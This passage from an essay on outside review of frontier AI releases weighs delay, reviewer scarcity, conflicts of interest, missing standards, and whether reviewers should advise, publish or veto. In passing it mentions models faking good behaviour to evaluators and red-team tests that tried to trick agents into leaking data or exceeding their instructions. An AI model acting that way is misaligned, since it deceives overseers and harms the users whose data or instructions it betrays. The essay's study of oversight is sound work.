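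**Delay** is a stronger objection for companies that release models every few weeks. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after it first said the model might be Critical. A 30-day review that started on the same day would have finished three days after the release. But OpenAI was still building the safeguards for most of that period, so a review of the finished system would have had to start later. Companies could save time by having reviewers study the overall risk argument between launches, then check only what has changed in each new model. Even checking the changes would take more than three days, judging by Apollo's caution about its own results.

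There are also **few qualified reviewers**. Anthropic admits that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing Risk Reports, and calls its approach an experiment. Strict rules on independence shrink the group further, because most people who understand frontier models have worked for a frontier company, own shares in one or have friends there. Splitting a report between specialists helps a little, and AISI has publicly released some of its testing tools, but neither quickly produces people who can judge whether a model is faking good behaviour. A law requiring deep audits of every company next year might therefore lead mostly to shallow ones.

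The hardest objection to answer is that companies choose their reviewers, give them access or pay them. A tester that wants access to the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. In its report, Irregular thanked OpenAI for its commitment to testing and security. The praise may be deserved, but readers cannot tell. The company can also control what a tester publishes. In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR was unusually open about working under a non-disclosure agreement and legal review.

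Anthropic's conditions address much of this on paper, since the Trust must approve the reviewers and they can publish their criticisms, but Anthropic still proposes the reviewers. Public funding removes the payment problem for an organisation like AISI, but it still needs a company's permission to test an unreleased model and had to work within the time it was given. An independent body that assigned reviewers to companies, with a legal right of access, would solve more of the problem than any company's own promises.

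Finally, reviewers have no agreed standard to apply. The test in OpenAI's framework is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so a reviewer can call the evidence weak but cannot easily say that the company has failed. Some narrower standards are in development. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, and in October AISI set out its views on best technical practice for developers. Even without an industry standard, reviewers can compare a company's claims with its evidence, as METR did when it found that Anthropic's case for "very low" risk was thin.

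### Advice, publication and the power to stop a release

A reviewer can advise a company privately, publish a judgement or, in principle, block a release. There is much more evidence for the value of advice than for the other two.

Outside advice has changed what companies test and how their products behave. At a two-day workshop, 25 scientists and biosecurity experts helped OpenAI decide which obstacles to a biological attack its tests should cover. Before OpenAI launched its always-on agents, called dots, in September, internal and outside testers tried to trick them into leaking data or exceeding their instructions. OpenAI then changed the rules on when a dot must ask for confirmation, repeated some of the tests, and found that the changes had worked in those scenarios. Irregular's work was also part of the evidence for rating Astra Critical, although OpenAI might well have reached that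 rating without it.

None of this required the company to do something it strongly opposed. Advice works best when the reviewer finds a problem that the company also wants to fix. If the company ignores private advice, nobody else will know.

A published review is harder to ignore. METR's criticism of the February Risk Report gave outsiders a specific claim to press Anthropic on, and AISI's results gave Socket grounds to challenge OpenAI's description of Astra. But no published review has clearly changed a decision to release a model. OpenAI kept Astra on sale after AISI's comparison came out. On the same day, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, but it attributed that decision to its own standards, and nothing public connects the decision to AISI's work.

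No outside reviewer in these cases could block a release, so they provide no direct evidence of how well a veto would work. In June 2026, the US government forced the withdrawal of two Anthropic models, which shows that an outside authority can take a model off the market. But without published criteria, the case is a poor guide to how expert reviewers would use a veto.

Anthropic recommends something close to an external veto. It writes that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate. Anthropic would prefer this to apply to every relevant developer, which is understandable, because a company that was the only one to accept a veto could lose its place to a competitor.

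A veto would give reviewers a lot of power before anyone has agreed on the standard they should apply. They might block a useful model because of a danger that never appears, or approve a bad one after three days of testing and make it look safer than it is. A more modest rule would be easier to introduce now. Reviewers would finish before the launch, and the company could overrule their objections only after publishing them with a reply. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to explain before selling Astra why it was comfortable with tests that AISI had not had time to complete.
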